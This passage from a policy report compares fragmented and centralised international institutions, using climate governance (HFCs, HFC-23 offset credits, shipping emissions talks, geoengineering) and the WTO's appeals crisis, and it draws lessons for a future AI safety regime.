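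Overlap also requires more staff time. Wealthy governments can send experts to every forum, but poorer ones often have to choose. Schmidtke and Hofmann found that low-income countries struggled when the WHO's members negotiated a pandemic agreement and revised the International Health Regulations at the same time. These countries had a formal right to take part in both negotiations but too few people to do so effectively.

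Other researchers think overlap gives weak states more options. A government that loses in one institution can try another, as developing countries did after TRIPS. States can also experiment in small groups, and a deadlock in one forum does not have to stop work elsewhere. *Too Complex to Fail* (Morin and Kim, 2025) argues that the complexity of global environmental governance helps it absorb shocks, such as the recent US disengagement, better than a more centralised system would.

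The seed case supports both sides. Developing countries found forums that would adopt their principles, while the United States found one that would enforce its rules. Overlapping institutions gave the weaker states a voice and some influence over norms, but not equal power over commercially important rules.

A single institution would not necessarily have served the weaker states better. They did well in the FAO, which was open to all states and where they were the majority, and badly in the trade talks, where access to the American market was the main source of bargaining power. Whether overlapping institutions harm weak states therefore depends on which single institution they would otherwise have had. If powerful states would control its membership and terms of entry, weaker states may prefer several institutions.

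The claim that small groups act faster also needs qualification. Biermann and colleagues point out that a small group of mostly rich countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol fairly quickly, but two years later only ten developing countries had ratified it. Of the thirteen developing countries where use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals seemed to be rising fastest, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined. China and India agreed to join only after substantial changes to the treaty, so the small group still had to negotiate with countries it had left out.

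### What systematic studies have found

Most of the evidence comes from studies of one field at a time. *Governance Fragmentation* reviewed 242 articles about global or transnational governance, selected from 6,831 social science articles from 2009 to 2018 that mentioned fragmentation. Climate change was by far the most common subject of the case studies, and the vast majority of the research was qualitative. The review found the literature still "fundamentally divided" on whether fragmentation does more good than harm.

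One of the few quantitative studies the reviewers found, Pratt (2018), supports the idea that institutions divide the work. Pratt used a dataset of more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring to look for deference, where one organisation accepts another's authority on a matter that both could regulate. The reviewers report that deference makes organisations more likely to focus their rule-making on separate parts of a problem. This is better evidence than a few well-chosen examples, although an organisation can defer in its policy documents and still compete for money and influence.

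In *Interface Conflicts 1.0*, Zürn and Kreuder-Sonnen assembled a dataset of 78 cases in which actors disagreed about overlapping international norms. They recorded whether the parties managed each conflict cooperatively, how the institutions changed, and how the outcome distributed gains and losses.

In *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025), Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn used cluster analysis, which groups cases by similarity, to study 77 conflicts between overlapping institutions. They separated conflicts that actors start for strategic reasons from those that arise as a side effect of institutions specialising. They argue that the effects of overlap depend on why a conflict began and how the parties manage it, and that the result can be closer integration or further fragmentation.

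This research explains why earlier studies of single cases reached opposite conclusions. It can't show how often overlap causes trouble, because its dataset contains only overlaps where a conflict occurred.

The broadest recent comparison is by Schmidtke and Hofmann, who combined 15 case studies with a review of earlier research. They covered five areas: trade and inequality, climate and biodiversity, health, migration and human rights, and digital policy. More institutions generally meant more and faster decisions, but often less ambitious ones. Forestry was an exception, where overlap between institutions had helped to raise ambitions. Accountability suffered in four of the five areas, partly because audits and complaints procedures usually cover only one organisation. The record in climate and biodiversity was mixed.

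Schmidtke and Hofmann concluded that overlap works best when the institutions have a recognised centre and the major states agree on the main goals. Their ratings make it hard to tell which matters more, because the two went together in all five policy areas. Trade, migration and digital policy had fragmented institutions and divided states, while climate and health had more coordination and somewhat aligned states. States that agree may find it easier to create a central institution, in which case the institution would explain less of why overlap works.

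### How to tell whether overlap will help

The table turns several conditions from the research into signs that an observer can check in a real case. The sign about unassigned tasks is an inference from the limits of division of labour, which the studies did not test directly.

| What to check | Overlap should help if | Overlap should harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Where the major states put their money and support | They back the same core institutions | They back rivals |
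| What each institution does about the others' decisions | It accepts them within an agreed division of work | It issues competing decisions |
| Whether the rules are compatible | A state can follow all of them | Following one means breaking another |
| Who does each necessary task | Each task has a body with the power to do it | Several bodies duplicate one task while another has nobody |
| Whether smaller states can take part | They have enough staff to follow the important talks | Decisions move between forums faster than they can follow |
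| What happens if one institution stalls | Another has the authority and resources to continue | The others can only hold meetings or give advice |

An observer should record the major states' positions before judging the results. Otherwise, the observer could easily see a failure and conclude that the states must have disagreed. The observer should also check each part of a problem separately, since states found a workable arrangement for staple crops while still fighting over the profits from other plant genes.

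Two institutions that govern the same problem may cooperate well and still leave a task undone. Even if they compete fiercely, one may provide a useful backup when the other fails. For a risk that could cause irreversible harm, an unassigned task matters more than some duplicated work, because duplication mainly wastes money while a gap can leave nobody able to act.

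## What did divided institutions do to climate policy?

Climate change is the best-documented case of governments dividing one problem among many institutions. The central treaty, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, sets the goal of avoiding dangerous warming but does not oblige any country to cut its emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, both made under the convention, deal with emissions directly. Governments also made climate policy elsewhere, including in the UN's transport agencies and under the treaties on ozone, ocean dumping and biodiversity.

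### The ozone treaty's substitutes

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Companies turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) for many of the same uses. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues use them as a leading example of contradictory environmental policy, because the ozone treaty encouraged the use of gases that the climate treaties were supposed to limit. No rule required ozone and climate officials to defer to each other or to the UN Environment Programme.

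The conflict was visible by 1997, when negotiators put HFCs on the Kyoto Protocol's list of six regulated gases. A refrigerator maker that switched to HFCs helped its government meet the Montreal Protocol but made its Kyoto target harder to meet. A country could still obey both treaties, for instance by choosing other coolants or by cutting carbon dioxide instead.

From 2009 several governments, beginning with small island states, proposed phasing down HFCs under the ozone treaty. India, China and others objected that HFCs do not damage ozone and therefore belonged in the climate talks. The overlap gave them a respectable argument for delay, since negotiators in each forum could say the issue belonged in the other. The parties finally adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 (Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015). It commits most countries to cutting their use of HFCs by 80 to 85% by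 the late 2040s, and some developing countries do not have to freeze their use until 2028.

Governments took nineteen years after Kyoto to correct the contradiction, and they did it by widening the mandate of the narrow ozone treaty. That treaty already had production controls, technical panels and a fund for developing countries, all of which suited HFCs.

### When the waste was worth more than the product

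Another problem involved HFC-23, a related gas that factories produce unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and Teflon ingredient. Most producers in rich countries were already capturing and destroying HFC-23 voluntarily, while those in developing countries released it into the air.

The Kyoto Protocol created a way to pay the factories to stop their emissions. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, a project that cut emissions in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas. Developed countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own targets. In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, Wara (2006) calculated what this meant for a typical factory.

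| For each kilogram of HCFC-22 | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced, at 3% of output | 0.03 kg |
| Equivalent in carbon dioxide, at 11,700 times the warming effect | 351 kg |
| Credits earned | 0.351 |
| Value of the credits, at €9 each | €3.16 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | €0.09 |
| Wholesale price of the HCFC-22 itself | €1.60 |

A factory could earn nearly twice as much from credits for destroying its HFC-23 waste as from selling its product. Burning HFC-23 is cheap, but the price of the credits followed the European carbon market, where companies had to make expensive cuts in carbon dioxide. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while rich countries were likely to pay €250 million to €750 million for about two-thirds of it.

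Of the credits due by 2012 from all projects then planned or under way, 37% were to come from just eleven HFC-23 projects. Renewable energy projects, which negotiators had expected to dominate the scheme, made up more than half of all projects but accounted for only 18% of the credits.

The scheme's board saw the danger that companies would make HCFC-22 just to destroy the by-product, so it admitted only existing capacity at plants with at least three years of production data from 2000 to 2004, and it capped the creditable waste at 3% of output. Wara found that the eleven plants reported average waste of 2.99%, although DuPont had achieved 1.3% at an American plant. Their output had also grown by 50% over two years, when analysts had predicted 33%. He called the evidence circumstantial, since the factories might have been meeting demand. China taxed the windfall from these credits at 65%,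 which gave its government a financial interest in the scheme's survival.

The problem persisted for years. In 2011 Indian producers were reporting twice as much revenue from credits as from refrigerant sales, according to a campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011). By then the scheme's administrators had proposed cutting the credits by two-thirds. The EU, the main buyer, barred HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013.

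Having separate treaties for climate and ozone made this worse. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, as NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* (2010) points out, and governments had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out most uses of it. Money raised under the climate treaty therefore rewarded production of a chemical that the ozone treaty was meant to eliminate.

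The overpayment itself, though, came from a rule inside Kyoto. Its negotiators had set exchange rates between six very different gases based on their warming effects, ignoring what each cost to remove. Wara suggested dividing the policy further, with separate agreements for separate gases and HFC-23 producers paid roughly what destruction cost them. Governments later moved partly in that direction with the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to destroy HFC-23 from these factories as far as practicable.

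The climate case is therefore poor evidence for unifying a field, though people often cite it against fragmentation. An AI regime that reduced biological, cyber and autonomy risks to a single capability score could repeat Kyoto's mistake of treating unlike things as interchangeable.

### Ships and planes

Emissions from a ship sailing between two countries do not clearly belong to either of them. Governments left these emissions, and those from international flights, out of national totals under both the 1992 convention and the Kyoto Protocol (UNFCCC 2005). The protocol required developed countries to limit them by working through the aviation agency ICAO and the shipping agency IMO, but it set no target or deadline.

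Very little happened for the next decade. Officials from the two agencies reported regularly to the climate convention's scientific and technical body, which responded in 2010 and again in 2011 that it had ["noted the information"](). *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol*, a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, complained that neither agency had agreed any binding measure in almost twelve years.

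One reason was that the climate treaties and the IMO follow conflicting principles. The treaties place heavier duties on rich countries than on poor ones, whereas the IMO has traditionally applied the same rules to every ship. *Climate Change and Reduction of Emissions of Greenhouse Gases from Ships* examines this conflict. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, so exempting the fleets of developing countries would have exempted much of world shipping. Governments therefore had to negotiate equal duties at the IMO.

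IMO members adopted binding efficiency standards for new ships in 2011. ICAO members agreed on an offset scheme, CORSIA, in October 2016, nineteen years after Kyoto. Airlines in the scheme pay for emission cuts elsewhere when the sector's emissions exceed a baseline, so they can comply without burning less fuel. More than 130 countries take part, and the airline industry expects the scheme to have dealt with about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by the end of 2026, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). The EU is considering extending its own carbon market to longer international flights, which would put some routes under two systems.

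Shipping took longer. In 2023 the IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions by about 2050, and in April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework to reach it. The vote was 63 to 16, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world's first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The framework would have tightened limits on a ship's emissions per unit of fuel energy. Ships that exceeded the limits would have had to buy "remedial units", with the proceeds going into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

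Formal adoption was due that October. Before the meeting, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed the fee. Saudi Arabia then called a vote on postponing the decision for a year, and the delay passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List. China, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay.

Members reopened the draft to amendments in the spring of 2026. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that it was still largely intact after talks in September. At the next session, which ended on 4 December, members again did not vote on adoption. They instead approved an outline for a different text, and Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's secretary-general expects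 the talks next April to concentrate on it.

The outline is weaker in several ways, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains. It replaces two sets of fuel targets with one that splits in two at an unspecified later date, and it leaves the targets undecided. It would also let shipowners invest in clean projects instead of paying into the fund, an option based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Since owners could earn returns on those investments, a company might profit from missing its target. If governments adopt the new rules, ships will have to comply from January 2030, thirty-three years after Kyoto.

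After the session, Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, talked of "taking the fight elsewhere", perhaps to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

The shipping case shows that giving a task to an institution does not ensure that anyone carries it out. The IMO had a clear subject, technical expertise and the power to make binding rules, but Kyoto's negotiators set no date by which the work would return to them if the agencies did nothing. Such a deadline would be easy to write into any division of labour on AI.

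Fragmentation is harder to blame for the recent delays. The IMO can decide by vote, so its members were able to approve the 2025 draft over the objections of sixteen governments. The climate convention works by consensus, so the same sixteen could have blocked the draft there. Pressure from a powerful state halted the framework, and a central body would have faced that pressure too.

### Geoengineering, one piece at a time

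No treaty covers all of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. Governments have instead dealt with the parts that fell under existing treaties.

In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron in the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands. Iron feeds plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol, two treaties against dumping waste at sea, took an interest because the plan involved putting material into the ocean. In 2008 they agreed that ocean fertilisation should go ahead only as legitimate scientific research. The same year, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to permit only small studies in coastal waters. A large experiment in the open ocean could therefore be acceptable under the London agreement but not under the biodiversity one.

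Neither decision was binding. In 2012 a private project put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the sea off western Canada. In 2013 the London Protocol's parties adopted a binding amendment on marine geoengineering, but more than a decade later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight could affect the whole planet, but fewer rules govern it. In 2010, members of the biodiversity convention extended their non-binding request to cover all geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, but the United States is not a member. In 2019, Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly only for an assessment of geoengineering, and withdrew the proposal after the United States, Saudi Arabia and others objected.

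Existing bodies responded to Planktos within about a year, which is fast for diplomacy. But their mandates covered a technique only if it affected the sea or wildlife, which had little to do with how dangerous it was.

### The case for a divided regime

The best-known defence of divided climate governance is *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), by Robert Keohane and the political scientist David Victor. They argued that governments had tried for two decades to build one comprehensive system and had instead produced a loose set of narrower ones. They gave three reasons to expect this to continue.

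Climate policy involves very different tasks, and a rule that suits forests may be useless for power stations. Governments also want different things, so many would have to make large concessions to join a single strict regime. Finally, states took up the problem at different times and in different ways, and they resist changes to institutions they have already invested in.

Keohane and Victor claimed that such an arrangement is flexible, since countries can cooperate on one subject without first settling all the others. They also claimed it is adaptable, since countries can change one part as science or politics changes and leave the rest in place. One of their examples is emissions trading, where willing countries can link their markets without waiting for a universal treaty.

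Cihon and colleagues mention another possible example, the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Some researchers think it helped by getting non-binding commitments from countries outside Kyoto's limits while the central talks were stalled. Critics can reply that voluntary promises were easy to make and gave those countries an excuse to stay outside those limits. The partnership closed in 2011, so its record can't settle the argument.

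Keohane and Victor defended only some divided arrangements. Their summary for policymakers, *The Regime Complex for Climate Change—Summary* (Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, 2010), warned that dispersed institutions can produce chaos, more points at which someone can veto action, and gridlock that deters investment. It set out six criteria for a good regime complex and rated the existing one low on all of them. The table pairs each criterion with an event from the climate record. The events were chosen for this report to apply the test, and several happened after Keohane and Victor wrote.

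| Criterion | What it requires | An event that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | The ozone treaty encouraged HFCs while Kyoto limited them |
| Accountability | Members face sanctions if they miss agreed standards | Canada left Kyoto in December 2012, just before the period covered by its cap ended |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate and most members comply | Airlines have a global offset scheme, but ships still have no global carbon price |
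| Determinacy | The rules are clear enough to support long-term investment | Shipowners are ordering vessels that last about 25 years without knowing the fuel rules |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would overturn the arrangement | The shipping framework stalled after one postponement vote |
| Epistemic quality | The rules fit the science, and members can correct them | Kyoto's exchange rates reflected atmospheric chemistry, but the HFC-23 windfall lasted for years |

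The shipping talks particularly challenge the claim about adaptability. Members adapted the framework to changed politics, as Keohane and Victor would expect, but the result was weaker. When an institution is open to revising its rules, opponents can use that openness to weaken them.

### The slow central track

Keohane and Victor compared the divided regime with what governments could realistically achieve together, drawing much of their evidence from the central negotiations. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. It needed ratification by 55 parties, including developed countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

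After the United States refused to join, Russia's ratification became essential. Negotiators had already given Russia generous terms. Its limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, and the collapse of Soviet industry had since taken it far below that level, so it could meet the target without doing anything and sell the surplus. Developing countries had no caps. Although the offset payments were a very inefficient way to cut HFC-23, Wara credits them with drawing many of these countries into the treaty, including the fast-growing economies whose emissions mattered most.

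Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each country writes its own pledge, reports on it and submits a new one every five years, and no one can penalise it for missing the target. Cihon and colleagues explain that negotiators kept legal duties few so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. This is the breadth-depth trade-off, in which stricter rules mean fewer countries join. The agreement entered into force in under a year, so central agreements can be fast, but this one was fast because countries had to commit to so little. The United States still left, rejoined and left again.

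Keeping almost every country inside has not made later decisions easier. In November 2026 the annual conference, COP31 in Turkey, ended two days late without a main agreement after nearly 200 countries failed to settle a dispute over fossil fuels. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, blamed "unbridgeable red lines", according to Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). Two weeks later the specialised shipping talks stalled as well.

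### Why did the ozone treaty do better?

The Montreal Protocol is the strongest argument for a narrow institution. Every UN member has joined it, and they have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. Its parties can tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification. From 1990 they paid developing countries' extra costs through a common fund, and they restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined.

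The Montreal Protocol has also done much to limit warming, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. Before the parties met in 2007, *Strengthening The Montreal Protocol* argued that tougher ozone rules might cut greenhouse gases by more than Kyoto would. The parties sped up the phase-out of HCFCs at that meeting.

The ozone treaty's problem was unusually manageable, however. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell the substitutes. Whole economies depend on fossil fuels, and fuel exporters have no comparable product to switch to. The treaty was also highly centralised within its own subject, so its record supports giving a narrow task to one strong body, not dividing a task among several.

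Nobody can compare divided climate governance with a unified regime, because governments never created one. A single body might have stopped the ozone treaty from promoting HFCs. But a delay like Kyoto's eleven-year start or a deadlock like COP31's might then have held up work on every subject, with no separate ozone treaty to make progress in the meantime. As in other fields, disagreement among governments could also have caused both the division and the poor results.

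HFCs come closest to a fair test, because the gases stayed the same while the institution changed. Governments made little progress on them for years in the climate talks, then agreed in Kigali in 2016 to a global phase-down under the ozone treaty. But the change of forum succeeded only after China had dropped its objection to it. In June 2013, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed to work together on HFCs through the ozone treaty.

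## What did a central institution achieve in trade, and where did it fail?

Unlike climate change, trade has a single central institution, the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose record is the best available test of centralisation. The WTO opened in January 1995 and now has 166 members, which account for the vast majority of world trade.

### One set of rules, one package, one court

The basic common rule is non-discrimination. Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) principle, a member that gives one trading partner a lower tariff must give it to every other member too. If Brazil cuts its tariff on German machine tools, Korean and Turkish machine tools get the lower rate as well. The principle comes from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which governments built the WTO.

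Until the 1990s, GATT members could choose which side agreements to join on subjects such as subsidies and technical standards. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, ended most of that choice. A government that wanted to join the WTO had to accept nearly all the agreements together, which negotiators call the single undertaking. The United States and the European Community then withdrew from the old GATT, so any country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

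The third common element was a court system. Under the GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, because adoption required everyone's consent. WTO members instead adopt a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, wants to reject it. Either side can first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which was designed to have seven judges. If the loser still does not comply, the winner may raise tariffs on its goods by an equivalent amount. Governments have used the system heavily. Brazil's complaint about American tariffs, which the two countries discussed in September 2026, is the 646th.

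### What members gained

WTO membership has increased trade between members by about 140%, according to an estimate in the WTO's own *World Trade Report*, which Feng (冯, 2026) described for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *WTO报告推演三种未来情景*. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little evidence that members traded more than non-members, but later studies with different methods found large gains.

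Further evidence is that no member has ever left the WTO and more than 20 governments are negotiating to join, according to remarks by one of its deputy heads in WTO Center's *DDG Nordquist*. By contrast, Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States has twice left the Paris Agreement.

The court's main benefit was giving governments an alternative to trade wars. *The World Trade Organization*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, credits dispute settlement with having "largely prevented damaging cycles of tariffs and retaliation". The United States and China nonetheless began a tariff war in 2018, when the Appellate Body could still hear cases.

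### Longer talks, larger packages

Cihon and colleagues use trade to show how slow centralised negotiation can be. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the number of parties, because the Uruguay Round also covered farming, services and intellectual property, and created the WTO. Both negotiations took place before the WTO existed, so neither can show that a central organisation slows governments down. They do show that talks take longer when more parties have to settle more subjects at once.

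The WTO's own attempt at a large package went worse. Ministers launched the Doha Round in November 2001 and planned to finish by January 2005. They again applied the single undertaking, under which no part of the deal was final until members had agreed on all of it. The talks broke down in July 2008, largely because the United States and India could not agree on how far developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged. By 2015 ministers could not agree on whether to continue the round.

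Members did better when they took subjects out of the package. They agreed on simpler customs procedures in 2013 and on limits to fishing subsidies in 2022, and both agreements are now in force. A central organisation can therefore negotiate one subject at a time. But its members then give up the exchanges that the Uruguay package allowed, such as accepting a loss on patents in return for a gain on textiles.

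### How one member stopped the court

WTO members adopt rulings almost automatically, but all of them must agree on each judge's appointment, as Rabobank's *The WTO dispute settlement crisis* explains. A single refusal therefore leaves a seat empty.

The United States began to use this power in May 2016, when the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge. The administration objected to "abstract discussions" in his opinions that it thought went beyond the Appellate Body's mandate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The WTO's Appellate Body Loses Its Quorum*. Members later filled that seat, but the Trump administration blocked further appointments as other terms ended. From October 2018, only three judges remained.

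Three judges must hear each appeal, and the body had only three left. On 9 December 2019 the United States rejected a last proposal to keep it working, as Reuters' *U.S. seals demise of WTO appeals bench, trade officials say* (2019) reported. Two of the judges' terms expired the next day. The remaining judge could not hear a new appeal alone, and her term ended in November 2020.

But losing governments kept their right to appeal. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a court with no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void", and in practice it gives the losing side back the veto it had under the GATT. Panels still hear cases, but *The WTO Appellate Body lost its ability to function yesterday* (2019), by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, warned that the system would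 lose its certainty and finality.

Beyond its objection to one judge, the United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Most other members still want the Appellate Body back, but the imbalance behind the complaint is real. The judges could issue binding interpretations every year, while governments, stuck in the Doha Round, could rarely agree on new rules to correct them.

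In 2020 a group of WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's dispute rules already let two governments take a dispute to arbitration, and MPIA members commit in advance to using it for appeals in disputes with each other. The arbitrators come from a standing pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026).

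China, Japan and the EU take part in the substitute appeal system, but the United States does not. If Brazil wins its tariff case, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. The substitute therefore works among governments that already accept binding rulings.

The failure came from the appointment rule as much as from centralisation. If members could have appointed judges by majority vote, the United States could not have emptied the appeals court by itself, though it could still have disobeyed the judges. Centralisation made the damage wider, because members relied on the same court for appeals over food safety, subsidies and patents. If each subject had had its own treaty and court, members would have lost only one court.

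### Where reform stands

In June 2022 WTO members set a deadline of 2024 to restore a working dispute system, and missed it. The 2026 ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March, did not settle the matter. It ended without a declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

WTO members even failed to renew an existing promise, first made in 1998, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), the United States wanted a long extension but Brazil would accept only about two years, so the promise lapsed.

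The tangible results came from smaller groups. More countries joined the MPIA, and 66 members decided to apply an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves, according to BusinessEurope's *14th WTO Ministerial fails to deliver key business priorities* (2026). But in October the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting the formal deposit of the agreement, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

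WTO reform talks continue on decision-making, development, fair competition and the organisation's basic purposes. The WTO (2026) reports that members saw "a clear shift toward more substantive and focused discussions" at a meeting on 23 October. Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe are less hopeful in Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). They found convergence only on helping developing countries use the dispute system, and knew of no movement even there since December 2024.

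On 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing judges. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

### Is trade fragmenting again?

WTO rules let countries form regional trade agreements and give one another lower tariffs than other members get. In August 2020, 305 such agreements were in force and notified to the WTO, according to Opportimes' *There are 305 regional trade agreements in the world* (2020). By 5 June 2026 the number was 383, and the WTO's *Regional Trade Agreements Database* listed another 67 that were in force but not notified. Part of the increase comes from Brexit, because the United Kingdom had to replace agreements that had covered it as an EU member.

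The number of agreements is a poor measure of how much trade they cover. In its March trade outlook, the WTO (2026) estimated the share of world goods imports that falls under each kind of tariff. The later column uses 2024 imports and the tariffs in force at the end of February 2026.

| Tariff treatment | 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MFN terms, no duty | 50% | 46% |
| MFN terms, with duty | 24% | 22% |
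| MFN terms, though a lower regional or other preferential rate was available | 6% | 5% |
| Preferential rate | 17% | 16% |
| Special tariff actions, such as the new American tariffs | 2% | 11% |

The share of trade on MFN terms fell from about 80% to about 72%. The share at preferential rates also fell slightly, so regional agreements were not the reason. Half of all trade in 2022 was duty-free under WTO terms, so a regional agreement could not lower the tariff on it. Some importers who qualified for a better rate didn't claim it, perhaps because the paperwork cost more than they would have saved.

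The decline came from tariffs that individual governments imposed or changed, and it was not steady. The share rose by 4.9 percentage points on 20 February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. It fell by 3.4 points four days later, when his administration imposed others under a different law. The estimate measures how much trade departs from MFN terms, whether the extra tariff is 1% or 50%.

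The WTO's common tariff rules have outlasted its appeals court by more than six years. They are in national customs schedules, which officials keep applying unless a government changes them. A regime whose rules require a new decision in each case would probably not have lasted as well without its court.

### Did trade rules weaken environmental treaties?

A strong institution can influence other institutions without giving them orders. Cihon and colleagues wrote that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures because they feared a conflict with WTO rules. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Cihon and colleagues cited earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves.

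The Montreal Protocol on ozone restricted trade with countries outside it, which helped bring countries in. Neither Kyoto nor Paris has a similar restriction. Negotiators of the 2000 biosafety protocol on genetically modified organisms fought over a clause on how it would relate to other treaties. They settled by writing both that the protocol does not change existing rights and that it is not subordinate to other treaties.

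But governments kept writing trade measures into environmental treaties after 1995. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets countries refuse imports of certain hazardous chemicals, and the Minamata Convention of 2013 restricts trade in mercury. From 2033, the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty will bar trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined it. In 2001 the Appellate Body also allowed the United States to keep its ban on imports of shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles, after American officials had begun applying the ban more flexibly.

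The claim that environmental treaties avoid trade measures is therefore too strong. Negotiators may still have dropped or softened some measures for fear of a trade dispute, which is hard to rule out because proposals that were never made leave no record. They may also have left trade measures out of Kyoto for a simpler reason, since far more goods depend on fossil fuels than on ozone-depleting chemicals.

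### The dispute over modified crops

The clearest conflict between trade and safety rules began in 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Community had stopped approving genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. They also challenged bans that six European countries had placed on crops the Community had already approved.

The Europeans wanted the panel to read the WTO's food safety agreement in light of the biosafety protocol, which lets a country refuse a modified organism when scientists are uncertain about its risks. Under the general law of treaties, interpreters must take account of other rules that apply "between the parties", so the panel had to decide which parties this meant.

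In its 2006 report, the panel took the phrase to mean all WTO members. None of the three complaining countries had ratified the protocol, so the panel did not have to take it into account. It said it could still consult other treaties as evidence of what words meant, as it might a dictionary, but found no need to do so here. It ruled that the Community had unduly delayed approvals and that the six countries had not based their bans on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether the crops were safe.

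Because few treaties include every WTO member, the panel's reading meant that a trade panel would almost never have to consider a safety treaty, even in a dispute between two countries that had both joined it. Other lawyers criticised this reading, and later panels do not have to follow it. But the case shows how much it matters which institution has a court. The biosafety protocol had no court comparable to the WTO's, so trade specialists decided how much weight the protocol carried.

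A country that banned imports of an AI model on safety grounds could face a similar complaint. It could invoke the WTO's exceptions for health or national security, but its defense would be stronger if the governments that wrote an AI safety treaty had also settled how the treaty relates to trade law.

### What carries over to dangerous technology?

Trade rules reward governments that follow them. A country that opens its market gets access to other markets, and its exporters press their government to keep its side of the bargain. If another member breaks the rules, some company loses sales and has a reason to complain. The injured country can then withdraw trade benefits of similar value from that member.

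These incentives are much weaker for safety rules. A government that restrains its AI developers gives up income or military advantage right away. In return it gets a lower chance of disaster, but so do countries that restrain nobody. If a developer secretly trains a forbidden model, foreign companies may not lose sales or even notice. A government that retaliated by letting its own developers do the same would add to the danger.

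WTO remedies also come late. A member that loses a case has to change its policy but does not normally have to pay for past harm. That may be tolerable for an illegal tariff, but not for an engineered pathogen or a model that its operators can't shut down. A safety regulator would need to find violations before they caused harm, so it could not wait for injured members to complain.

The WTO also could not rely on governments to report on themselves. Members have to notify one another of their subsidies, but from 2015 to 2024 only 59% did so, and 77% of the notifications were late, according to the *World Trade Report* figures that Feng (冯) cites. Members reported this poorly even though they gain from the system as a whole.

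Countries accepted WTO rules they disliked because staying out would have meant losing access to large markets. An AI regulator might attract members similarly if only members could buy advanced chips or sell AI services in the main markets. That would work poorly on a country that makes its own chips and has a large home market.

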